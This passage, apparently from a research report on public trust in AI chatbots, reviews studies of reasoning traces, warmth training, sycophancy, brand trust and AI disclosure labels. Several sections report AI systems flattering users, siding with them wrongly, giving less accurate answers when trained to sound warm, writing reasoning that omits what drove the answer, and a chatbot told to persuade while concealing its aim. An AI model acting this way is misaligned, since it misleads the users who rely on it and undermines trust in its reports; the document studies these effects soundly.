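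The fall in trust may have been justified, since the orange statements were in dispute. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so it is unclear whether they doubted the orange sentences in particular or the entire answer. They also spent about five seconds less on each page than people who saw plain answers, so the highlighting evidently did not prompt them to study the disputed statements more closely.

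A confident tone can affect people without changing how much trust they report. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation with a short description, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers had inserted errors into much of the reasoning and varied its wording, using "might" and "perhaps" in some versions and "definitely" and "without doubt" in others.

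Confident wording reduced the odds of a participant reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. It had no detectable effect on how much participants agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system, so a questionnaire about trust alone would have missed the effect. Part of the reduction may have been harmless, because the analysis also included sound reasoning, and participants sometimes reported errors that were not there.

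### Displayed reasoning

Many models now write out a long series of steps, often called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and some products display it. To a user, the trace looks like a way to inspect how the model works. If it were, it could support what Jacovi and colleagues called intrinsic trust, which is trust based on the model's own reasoning.

But a trace is more text from the same model, and it may leave out what determined the answer. Suppose the woman with the sore back writes that one ibuprofen will surely be fine, and the model agrees because its training rewarded agreement. The trace might discuss doses and how long to take the drug without mentioning her remark. Earlier research has found that models' explanations can be unfaithful in this way, and that sound traces are only loosely correlated with correct answers. In many products, users do not see the trace itself. According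 to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary instead.

Reading a reasoning trace can still help a user spot a sum that does not add up or a fact she knows to be false. But she cannot tell from it whether the steps on the screen produced the answer, or whether the model ignored something important that she does not know about.

Palod and colleagues tested whether traces help people who cannot check an answer themselves. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers divided the 125 participants equally into five groups and showed each group something different alongside the answers.

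| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and made no difference to wrong ones, so it seems to have reduced underreliance without affecting overreliance. This does not quite support their conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument fits that conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Arguments for and against gave the best result on wrong answers, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points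 may be chance.

More worryingly, people are evidently poor judges of whether they have understood the model. When participants found a trace helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, they accepted 87% of answers and 56% of their judgements were correct, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. Overall, they rated full traces the least helpful of the four kinds of explanation. They rated the one-sided arguments the most helpful, although a different model had written these afterwards without access to how the first one had worked.

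Readers also notice mistakes much more easily than omissions. In Park and colleagues' experiment on moral verdicts, participants reported an error in 69% of traces that contradicted themselves and 66% of traces with invented details, but only 39% of traces that skipped an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of sound traces. Omissions were also the most common error the researchers found in traces from six models in ordinary use. This is a serious limitation for medical questions, where every sentence of an answer can be accurate and the answer can still leave out a drug interaction.

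Participants who agreed with a verdict generally also said they trusted the system (correlation 0.82), and they were somewhat less likely to report errors. People who like a conclusion may read the reasoning less carefully, or people who spot an error may stop agreeing, but the correlation does not show which.

The layout of a reasoning trace also affects how well people find errors in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, presented reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats to 50 people recruited in university classes. When the reasoning was a plain series of steps, participants located a planted error 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of sound traces. When it began with a plan and then carried it out, they located only 57.1% of errors and wrongly reported one in 19.2% of sound traces. The format with a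 plan was still the narrow favourite, with 13 votes to 11 for plain steps.

These success rates are probably higher than users could manage at home, because Lim and colleagues showed each person all six versions of the same problem, which let participants compare a faulty trace with a sound one. But Palod and colleagues also found a gap between what people liked and what helped them. A company that chooses a format by asking users which they prefer may choose one that makes errors harder to find.

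### Warmth

Companies increasingly train chatbots to sound warm, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that this also changes the content of their answers. They rewrote thousands of chatbot replies in a more caring style while keeping the same information, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They tested the original and warm versions of each model on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

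On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models. The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points. The gap grew to 11 points when the user's message included a false belief, and to 12 when the user also expressed an emotion. So the woman with the sore back would be at greater risk from a warm model if she said that the pain was making her miserable and that one tablet would surely do no harm.

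The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so the training had not simply damaged them. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations, and these were about as accurate as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

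*Nature* published the study in April 2026. In their announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that training for warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". That figure is the upper end of the range, and the average of 7.4 points is a better guide to what users should expect.

For these models, warmth was a sign of lower accuracy, since the kinder version of a model was more likely to be mistaken. Users can't easily apply this because they rarely see two versions of the same model side by side. The friendliest chatbot on the market isn't necessarily the least accurate, because companies' models differ in much more than tone. The study tested models, not people, so it doesn't show whether users believe a wrong answer more readily when it sounds kind.

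### Flattery and human-like wording

A chatbot can flatter a user without making a false statement of fact. If someone describes a quarrel with her sister and the chatbot replies that her reaction was perfectly understandable, she has no reference source to check that against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common such replies are. They gave eleven AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

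Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of such a post and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, people who received flattering replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.1 and 1.6 points in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.3, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively.

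In the imagined disputes this comes close to overreliance, because people adopted a verdict that the forum had rejected. In the real conflicts no outsider knew who was right, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The third experiment still shows that a chatbot can change how people see their own quarrels in one conversation.

Flattery also increased trust, but by less than it increased people's sense of being in the right. In a preprint that covers the first and third experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that trust in the model's competence was 6% higher after flattering replies to imagined disputes and 8% higher after flattering conversations about real ones. Trust in its moral qualities, such as truthfulness and integrity, rose by 6% and 9%. In both experiments, people were 13% more inclined to use the model again for similar questions. Their sense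 of being in the right rose by 62% and 25%, so anyone judging the harm from the trust ratings alone would have greatly underestimated it.

In the live conversations, the researchers instructed the non-flattering chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore reflect people's dislike of harsh criticism rather than a liking for flattery. A third chatbot that weighed both sides would have helped to separate these effects.

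The first experiment also tested human-like wording. Half of the participants read replies in the style of a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you", and the rest read neutral, machine-like ones. The style made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Friendly wording raised trust in the model's moral qualities by about 0.4 points on a 0 to 7 scale, but apparently only in replies that criticised the user, and the margin of error was wide. So friendly wording may increase moral trust in a model that criticises the user without making the criticism more effective.

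People did not seem to recognise flattery. According to Cheng and colleagues, participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. This makes a flattering chatbot more dangerous than an openly partisan friend, whose support most people know to discount. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view, which might help users identify flattery. But a model could easily add a sympathetic sentence about that person and still conclude that the user was right.

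### The GPT-4o rollback

These findings help to explain why users who tried OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, seemed to like it before the company had to withdraw it. Cheng and colleagues' participants also rated the quality of flattering replies about 9% higher. One would therefore expect a flattering model to get favourable reactions in a short trial, and those reactions are weak evidence of the quality of its advice.

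The public, by contrast, criticised the new version as overly sycophantic. One likely reason is that ChatGPT's regular users could compare it with the previous week's version, whereas each participant in the experiments saw only one kind of reply. The update's flattery was also more blatant than in the experiments, where the replies mostly gave reasons why the user's actions were understandable.

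The flattering replies to imagined disputes came from a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024, five months before the update. That version had not caused a comparable outcry, yet its replies made people feel more in the right and less inclined to apologise. Withdrawing the update removed an extreme form of flattery, but a milder form had existed before it. A company that waits for complaints will probably catch only the flattery that users can recognise.

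## Brand, provider and country of origin

OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and then withdrew it, but the product was called ChatGPT throughout, so a user who relied on the name trusted the better and worse models equally. Yet the name is often all a new user knows about a model. She may have heard of the product or the company, seen the company's chief executive on television, or know which country the model comes from, and she can trust one of these without trusting the others.

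### Trust transfer

Trust transfer means extending trust from a known source to something associated with it. A woman who has used Google's search engine for twenty years may trust Gemini, Google's chatbot, the first time she opens it. Jake Moffatt had never tested Air Canada's chatbot before he relied on it, but it was on the airline's website. The source can also be a state. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who trusted their local government and political leaders also tended to trust the AI systems the government used.

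Whether it is reasonable to extend trust in a company's other products to its chatbot depends on whether the user is judging ability or integrity. Ability is specific to a domain, so Google's good search results are only limited evidence that Gemini knows about warfarin. Integrity carries over better, because the same executives decide what the company admits about both products and what it does with the data from each. Someone who thinks a firm misused her photographs has a fair reason to worry about what it will do with her medical questions, even if its chatbot answers them well.

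Gemini's progress in Japan may be an example of trust transfer. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses data from Morning Consult, which polls people in more than 40 countries about thousands of brands. Google Search is the most trusted brand in Japan, ahead of Panasonic and Toyota. Gemini's share of users there rose by more than 15 percentage points between April 2025 and April 2026, and people now trust it as much as ChatGPT, which used to be well ahead. Laughlin thinks Google's standing gave Gemini an advantage. That is plausible, but ChatGPT gained as many users without a famous search engine behind it, and some people may have come to trust Gemini by using it.

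### Trust in answers and in brands

The level of trust a survey finds depends heavily on what it asks about. The *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, covers nine countries, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Simon (2026), one of its co-authors, writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that most users trust what AI tells them on the matters they consult it about. The share was 75% for factual questions, 76% for advice and 72% for news. These figures leave out people who distrust AI too much to use it for these purposes, so they are bound to be higher than the figure for the whole public.

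For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov asked people in six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) about their trust in specific AI brands, surveying about 2,000 in each country. On average 29% trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Gemini, and 12% each trusted Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Fewer than 10% trusted most of the other brands, mainly because few people had heard of them. More people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it in most of the countries, but not in the UK.

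Awareness may also explain part of ChatGPT's lead. Between 68% and 79% of people had heard of it, depending on the country, so about two in five of them trusted it. Gemini was familiar to 59% of Americans but only 36% of Danes. If its average awareness was between those figures, 31% to 50% of the people who knew Gemini trusted it, and ChatGPT may have had no lead among people who knew both.

Morning Consult's American figures are easier to interpret because they separate distrust from lack of opinion. The company asks whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing". The table gives the answers for six brands from March and April 2026, and its last column is calculated from the others.

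| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 50% |

Equal shares of people trust Meta AI and Gemini, but twice as many distrust Meta AI as Gemini. Anthropic looks far less trusted than OpenAI in the first column and somewhat more trusted in the last. The few people with an opinion about Anthropic probably follow AI more closely than most, so the last column doesn't predict what others would think if they got to know the company.

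The wording "to do the right thing" also concerns conduct. A person could say she trusts a brand a lot because it has never leaked her data, without having any view on how often its model is wrong. None of these surveys asked people to compare brands on accuracy in a particular subject, which a user with a medical question would need to know.

### Products, makers and leaders

People seem to think better of AI products than of the companies that make them. In Morning Consult's American data, ChatGPT has a net trust of 18 points (the percentage of people who trust it minus the percentage who distrust it), while its maker, OpenAI, has about 9. Some of this gap may arise because more people know the product than the company. It may also arise because many people have used ChatGPT and found it helpful, but know OpenAI mostly from the news.

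British polls give a similar impression. YouGov's *As OpenAI reportedly prepares an IPO* reports that people in the UK who have heard of ChatGPT regard it more highly than the average AI brand in almost every respect. This is despite concerns about OpenAI's effect on privacy and intellectual property, and a court battle between its head, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk. But Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies. In August, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) also reported less trust in AI's makers than in AI itself.

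Trust is lower when surveys ask about the AI industry instead of individual companies. The ten leading AI brands had an average net trust of 8.5 in the United States in April 2026, down from a peak of about 12 the previous October. When Morning Consult asked 1,048 Americans in May whether "AI companies" could be trusted to use AI responsibly, net trust was −14, higher than for large tech companies (−18) or the federal government (−28). Gallup (2026) asked about businesses in general and found that 27% of Americans trusted them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

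The leaders of these companies are trusted least. In Morning Consult's May survey, only 12% of Americans agreed that the leaders of US AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, while 28% agreed that the companies are run by people who are not trustworthy. At least 60% endorsed neither statement, so the 12% figure reflects a lack of opinion as much as hostility. In a poll of young people reported by TechSpot, 26% trusted Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, and 24% trusted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The two men have very different public profiles and their companies make different products, but their scores are almost the same, so respondents may have been judging tech executives as a type.

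Users have different reasons to care about the product, the company and its leaders. For judging whether an answer is right, the product's record matters most. A user who enters her medical history depends on the company, which decides how long to keep it and who can see it. Leaders matter mainly because they decide what to release and what to admit, as when Anthropic and OpenAI reported their own agents' misbehaviour. Distrust of a chief executive may therefore be a good reason to doubt his company's account of how safe its next model is, though it is a poor reason to reject an answer about ibuprofen.

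### Using a product while distrusting its maker

Separate national percentages for using AI and distrusting it do not show that the same people do both, although headlines often present the combination as a paradox. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, for example, reports worries about privacy and trust alongside the finding that half of Britons use AI every week.

In a February poll with *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all. These shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% of Americans had used AI without much trusting it. However, only 23% used it regularly and 35% trusted it at least a fair amount, so every regular user could be among those who trusted it. The Reuters Institute's finding that about three quarters of users trust the answers suggests that most, though not all, regular users trust AI.

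Some people use AI models without thinking them especially reliable. When the Reuters Institute asked why people use AI, 64% chose getting an answer faster and more easily, and 56% chose being able to interact with it in ordinary language. Only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Simon concludes that trust is not central to why people rely on these systems. That seems right about what attracts them, but it does not show that trust is unnecessary, because a fast answer would be of little use to someone who expected it to be wrong. People may need only enough trust to consider an answer good enough for their purpose, and then choose the most convenient source.

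It is even easier to distrust a company and still use its product. A person who thinks Meta is careless with personal data may ask Meta AI for a pancake recipe, because the recipe reveals nothing about her and Meta gains nothing by getting it wrong. Her employer may have chosen Copilot for her, or Gemini's answer may appear at the top of her search results before she has decided whether she wants it. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 57% of people had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine in the past week. Such use is not evidence that people trust the provider.

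A provider's growing number of users doesn't necessarily show that the public trusts it. In the United States, chatbot use and trust in AI brands have recently moved in opposite directions. Self-reported use of chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, according to Laughlin, while average trust in AI brands fell during the last six months of that period. Seven of the ten leading brands lost trust over the year to April 2026, and only Gemini gained substantially, by six points.

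### ChatGPT abroad and DeepSeek at home

Trust in ChatGPT varies widely between countries. Morning Consult measured net trust in 28 of them and found scores of 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India and 56 in Brazil, compared with 18 in the United States, 11 in the UK and 3 in Canada. Most of this variation can't come from differences in accuracy, because the product is much the same everywhere. The model may work better in some languages than others, but that would favour English speakers, who trust it least. People in different countries also differ in how readily they choose the positive end of a scale and in what alternatives they have. Someone with no doctor nearby may compare a chatbot with having no advice, while someone in Toronto may compare it with a free clinic.

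Huang and colleagues studied one possible cause, trust in one's own government, by comparing a Chinese model with an American one. They surveyed adults in mainland China online between February and April 2025, and 405 of 476 respondents passed an attention check. Participants had to have used at least one Chinese AI product, such as DeepSeek, and one foreign product, such as ChatGPT, in the previous three months. The survey measured two kinds of trust in AI on five-point scales. Cognitive trust is a judgement that the system is competent and reliable. Affective trust is an emotional bond with the system and a sense that it means well. The survey also measured institutional trust, or confidence in the integrity, competence and regulatory capacity of the country's governing institutions.

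Affective trust in the two models was nearly equal among people with little trust in government, but not among those with a lot.

| Trust in government | Affective trust in DeepSeek | Affective trust in ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

People who trusted the government more also judged DeepSeek's competence and reliability more favourably relative to ChatGPT's, as one would expect if trust transfers from a state to the products it regulates. Affective trust in ChatGPT was also slightly higher in the second group, by 0.14 points, which transfer from the Chinese state cannot easily explain. Some people are probably just more trusting of both governments and chatbots. Subtracting ChatGPT's rise from DeepSeek's rise of 0.48 leaves about a third of a point, which is therefore a better estimate of the transfer.

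Huang and colleagues offer a more ambitious theory, which they call the institutional prism. They argue that trust in government changes what people take a model's origin to mean, as well as how much they trust the model. China restricts access to ChatGPT, so many users there connect through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide their location. People who trust the government may see the restriction as a sign that the foreign model is risky, while those who don't may see it as a sign that the model is independent, and so prefer it. The results for affective trust only partly fit this theory, because people with low trust in government still rated DeepSeek very slightly above ChatGPT. A simpler theory, that these people have less trust in government to transfer to a domestic model, would explain this equally well.

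The study also surveyed people only once, with no random assignment, so it cannot show that trust in government causes trust in DeepSeek. National pride could produce both, and the survey began just after DeepSeek's R1 model had attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. Many respondents were students, and all had used foreign AI despite the restrictions, so they are unlikely to be typical of the Chinese public. A slow or unreliable connection could also have made ChatGPT seem worse, regardless of its country of origin. People may be cautious about expressing distrust of the government in an online questionnaire, in which case some of the high-trust group would belong in the low-trust group.

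The researchers did not vary the models' names separately from the models themselves. DeepSeek and ChatGPT also differ in how they write Chinese, what they will discuss and how well they perform, and each respondent judged all of this together. Measuring the effect of the name alone would require showing people DeepSeek answers labelled ChatGPT and ChatGPT answers labelled DeepSeek.

### The same advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

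A preregistered experiment in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* comes closer to isolating the effect of a name. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional patient received health advice. They randomly assigned participants to be told that the adviser was a licensed nurse called Nurse Dobson answering through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use.

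Each participant read one conversation about whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, one about whether to go to hospital with chest discomfort, and one about freezing eggs to preserve fertility. In the first two, the researchers also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. For example, some participants read that the patient with chest discomfort should seek emergency care, while others read that a heart attack was unlikely and the patient should treat acid reflux. Both versions were accurate for the patient described. Participants rated how credible the advice was and whether the patient should follow it, and later rated the adviser's competence and benevolence.

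People found advice from the human nurse more credible than advice from either AI. But whether the advice sounded right mattered about as much as who gave it, and sometimes more. People found unexpected advice less credible, especially about chest discomfort. This caution may be sensible, since staying at home with a heart attack is far worse than making an unnecessary trip to hospital. It also means a trusted name may not be enough to get people to accept correct advice that surprises them.

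The effect of the name varied with people's views of medicine, as participants who were more sceptical of medical authority rated the human nurse as less competent and the AI nurse as more competent. So a nurse's licence earns trust mainly from people who trust the profession that grants it, just as Chinese regulation seemed to help DeepSeek mainly among people who trust the regulator. Landrum and colleagues suggest that AI could shift trust in health advice from some sources to others without lowering it overall. This could help sceptics who would otherwise ask nobody, if the AI's advice is correct.

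In some versions of the fertility conversation, the advice had a liberal or conservative slant. The slant affected how biased the advice seemed to people, but this effect did not differ significantly between advisers. There was therefore no clear evidence that a reputation for machine-like neutrality made ChatGPT or the AI nurse seem less biased when their advice was slanted.

The three labels differ in more than name. Nurse Dobson is a person who could lose their licence. The AI nurse's description included a claim about its training but named no maker, so comparing it with ChatGPT means comparing a specialist with a generalist as much as comparing two brands. Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who could not identify the adviser. This ensured that the remaining participants had noticed the label, but it probably made the label's effect larger than it would be among people glancing at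 a screen. Because all the advice was accurate, the experiment could not show whether any label makes people accept wrong advice.

### What would isolate a brand effect

A better test would show every participant the same answers, half of them wrong, and randomly assign whether they are attributed to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, an invented company, or no named provider. Any difference between the groups would then be due to the name. The invented company would help separate the effect of a good reputation from that of familiarity, because it would be unfamiliar and have no reputation. Participants would also need a reason to care about being right, such as a payment for each correct decision.

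The researchers would then have to count acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. Suppose the name ChatGPT raised acceptance of both by ten percentage points. People would reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones. Whether they were better off would depend on how accurate the model was and how much harm each kind of mistake did. An average trust rating would rise in either case, so researchers couldn't use it to tell whether people were better or worse off.

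There seem to be no published experiments of this kind with human judges and real AI brands, so the size of the effect is unknown. This is surprising, because the test needs little more than a set of answers and some logos, and companies spend heavily on the assumption that brands influence people. In the surveys, people report different levels of trust in different brands, but these differences could also come from who knows each brand and which products they have tried.

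### When a brand is diagnostic

A brand can help a user choose between models, but it cannot help her tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, because it appears on both. If a well-known chatbot answers 85% of drug questions correctly and an obscure app answers 70%, choosing the well-known one would spare her 15 wrong answers in every hundred. If two well-known chatbots score 86% and 84%, the choice hardly matters, even if polls show that the public trusts one far more.

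A brand is probably most useful for ruling out the worst options. An established provider has a reputation to protect, whereas the maker of an unknown app can abandon its name after a scandal and start again under another. But if users can't discover errors themselves, the provider's reputation suffers only if journalists, researchers or regulators find and publicise them.

Brands also gain and lose favour for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In YouGov's *UK AI brand rankings report 2026* (2026), the share of people who preferred Gemini to other AI tools rose from 7.0% in March to 11.4% in July, while Google was promoting it. Gemini may also have improved in that time, but the rise alone does not show that it did. Politics affects trust too. In the United States, average net trust in AI brands is 18.8 among Republicans and 10.9 among Democrats, although both use the same models. John Gerzema,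 who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that every AI firm in a group his company tracks, except Anthropic, had "shifted to the right". Democrats who trust a chatbot less for this reason may be judging the company's politics fairly, but they have not learned whether the chatbot's medical answers are accurate.

A model's country of origin is likewise a reasonable guide to which government can demand the provider's data and which political subjects the model may avoid. A user in Berlin might sensibly prefer one country's model for a question about Taiwan but have no preference for a question about warfarin. However, the surveys suggest that most people form a single attitude to a brand, although these surveys rarely measure anything more specific.

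Finally, how well a brand guides users depends on how consistent the provider is. One name may cover a fast model for free users and a better one for paying users, and the provider can replace either overnight. The April 2025 update to ChatGPT made it flatter people. If the update had instead raised its error rate on drug interactions from 15% to 25%, few users could have noticed, and the rest would probably have trusted the name as much as before.

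## Labels that say AI was used and warnings that it can err

Most chatbots display a small notice under the chat box stating that they can make mistakes. An AI label is a different kind of disclosure, which states that AI wrote a text, such as a health article, or helped to make a work, such as a piece in a designer's portfolio. The label lets people take this into account, for instance by wondering whether anyone read the text before it went out. The error warning is for people who already know they are using AI, and is meant to stop them relying on wrong answers. The woman with the sore back would learn nothing from an AI label on a chatbot, but she might from one on an email from her doctor's practice if a model had written the advice about ibuprofen in it.

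### The penalty for admitting AI use

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who consistently trusted people and firms less after learning that they had used AI. The university's summary, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he graded with AI. Investors' trust in firms fell by 18% when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed it fell by 20%.

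Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed its output. Schilke and Reimann also found that it made no difference whether people disclosed their AI use by choice or because they had to. The loss of trust was smaller among participants who liked new technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

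Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, which is the sense that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divides this into three impressions. Observers first see the use of AI as unusual, then doubt the person's commitment to the job and the authenticity of her work, which reduces their trust. Two experiments found this pattern. Schilke and Reimann had also asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who had started screening job applicants with ChatGPT. Seventy-six had concerns, describing her as "taking the easy route" or her method as not common practice.

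The written answers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers had already defined moral legitimacy to these participants as doing what is right and sincere, which may have prompted many of them to write about sincerity. If the account is right that people distrust AI use partly because it is unusual, the penalty should shrink as more people use AI at work. In an article from the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann write that nobody yet knows whether it will. The part of the penalty that comes from doubts about effort may last longer, since people can disapprove of a shortcut even when everybody takes it.

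Trust fell furthest when a third party, rather than the user, revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector. This is an argument for disclosure only if discovery is likely. Suppose that disclosure would lower a client's trust in a designer by 20 points and exposure would lower it by 40. If she thinks the chance of exposure is below one half, she expects to lose less trust by saying nothing. Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty for disclosure may encourage concealment and punish those who follow the rules, even when their work is just as good. By Spence's reasoning about signals, this is the wrong way round, because honest people lose trust by admitting to AI use while successful concealers do not.

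These experiments measured trust in the person who used AI, not in the AI. They also don't show that people were wrong to lose trust. A student who expected her professor to read her essay has learned something relevant if she finds out a program graded it. Losing nearly as much trust in someone who only had AI check her spelling is harder to justify.

### Whether an AI label improves anyone's judgement

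Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested labels on the text itself, using answers to health questions written by health professionals or by a language model. They labelled each answer as the work of a professional or of AI, sometimes falsely. In a survey of 142 people, participants trusted the model's text more than the professionals' text, but they also trusted text labelled as human more than text labelled as AI, whoever had written it. A laboratory study with 40 people had similar results. The label also affected where participants looked and their physical responses, including skin temperature.

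Participants preferred the model's writing based on the text but rated it lower because of the label. Trust ratings cannot show whether the label misled them, because that depends on which answers were more accurate. The label lowered trust in AI answers generally, so it did not help participants tell good ones from bad ones.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, came closer to measuring judgement. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy. One argued that since fear of snakes had long kept people in Nepal alive, they should stick to the tradition. Each participant saw either the same label on all 32 comments or no label. In fact, people had written all the comments with help from AI. The table gives the average rating for the fallacious comments on a five-point scale, with higher numbers for reasoning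 that participants thought was better.

| Label on the comments | Rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Participants rated the well-reasoned comments about equally under every label, at 3.84 on average. Those who believed that a human was the main author therefore rated them only about half a point higher than the badly reasoned ones, while those who saw no label rated them almost a point and a half higher. The participants who believed a human was the main author also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

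Participants caught as many fallacies with no label as under an "AI" label, so the AI label didn't help, but they caught fewer under a "human" label. Schemes that certify work as human-made may therefore make readers less likely to notice fallacies. The finding applies less clearly to an ordinary news feed, where some items have labels and others don't, because each participant saw only one kind of label. Nahar and colleagues had also just taught everyone what a fallacy is, so the participants without a label were probably more alert than most readers.

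Suppose a label lowers belief in everything it appears on. A website publishes 100 health articles written by a model, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. If the label leads readers to reject an extra tenth of each group, they reject eight more correct articles and two more wrong ones. The label helps them only if believing a wrong article does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That may be true for drug doses, where a reader who rejects a correct article can still ask a pharmacist, but it probably isn't true for most subjects. This threshold rises as models become more accurate.

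The label could still help readers choose between sources if AI text on a subject were wrong more often than human text, but readers would have to know when this is the case, which varies by subject and model. Studies of news headlines cited in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) suggest that readers distrust AI-labelled text without making this distinction. Participants judged headlines with an AI label less accurate than the same headlines with a human label, whether or not the headlines were true.

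An AI label does not always lower belief. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found the effect in its title but few wider ones. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a message about a public policy, with a label naming an AI model or a human expert as the author, or with no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but it did not significantly change how accurate they thought the message was, how far it moved their opinions, or whether they would share it. One possible reason for the difference is that Sun and colleagues showed each person both kinds of label, which invites comparison, while participants in the 1,601-person experiment saw at most one.

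### Telling people what a chatbot is for

Most people who see an AI label on a chatbot already know that it is AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Some saw no disclosure, some saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and some saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that aim.

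Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. When people could read the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. These participants also rated the conversation as more manipulative and argued back more in their own minds, though they were no angrier.

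These participants already knew the chatbot was AI, but the disclosure told them its purpose, which probably explains most of the difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they cannot say which mattered most. Less persuasion also doesn't mean better judgement. They did not measure whether people ended up with truer beliefs, and some of those whom the chatbot persuaded may have learned something. They also point out that such a disclosure is reliable only if whoever writes it is honest, which is a reason to have someone audit it.

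### The notice that a chatbot can make mistakes

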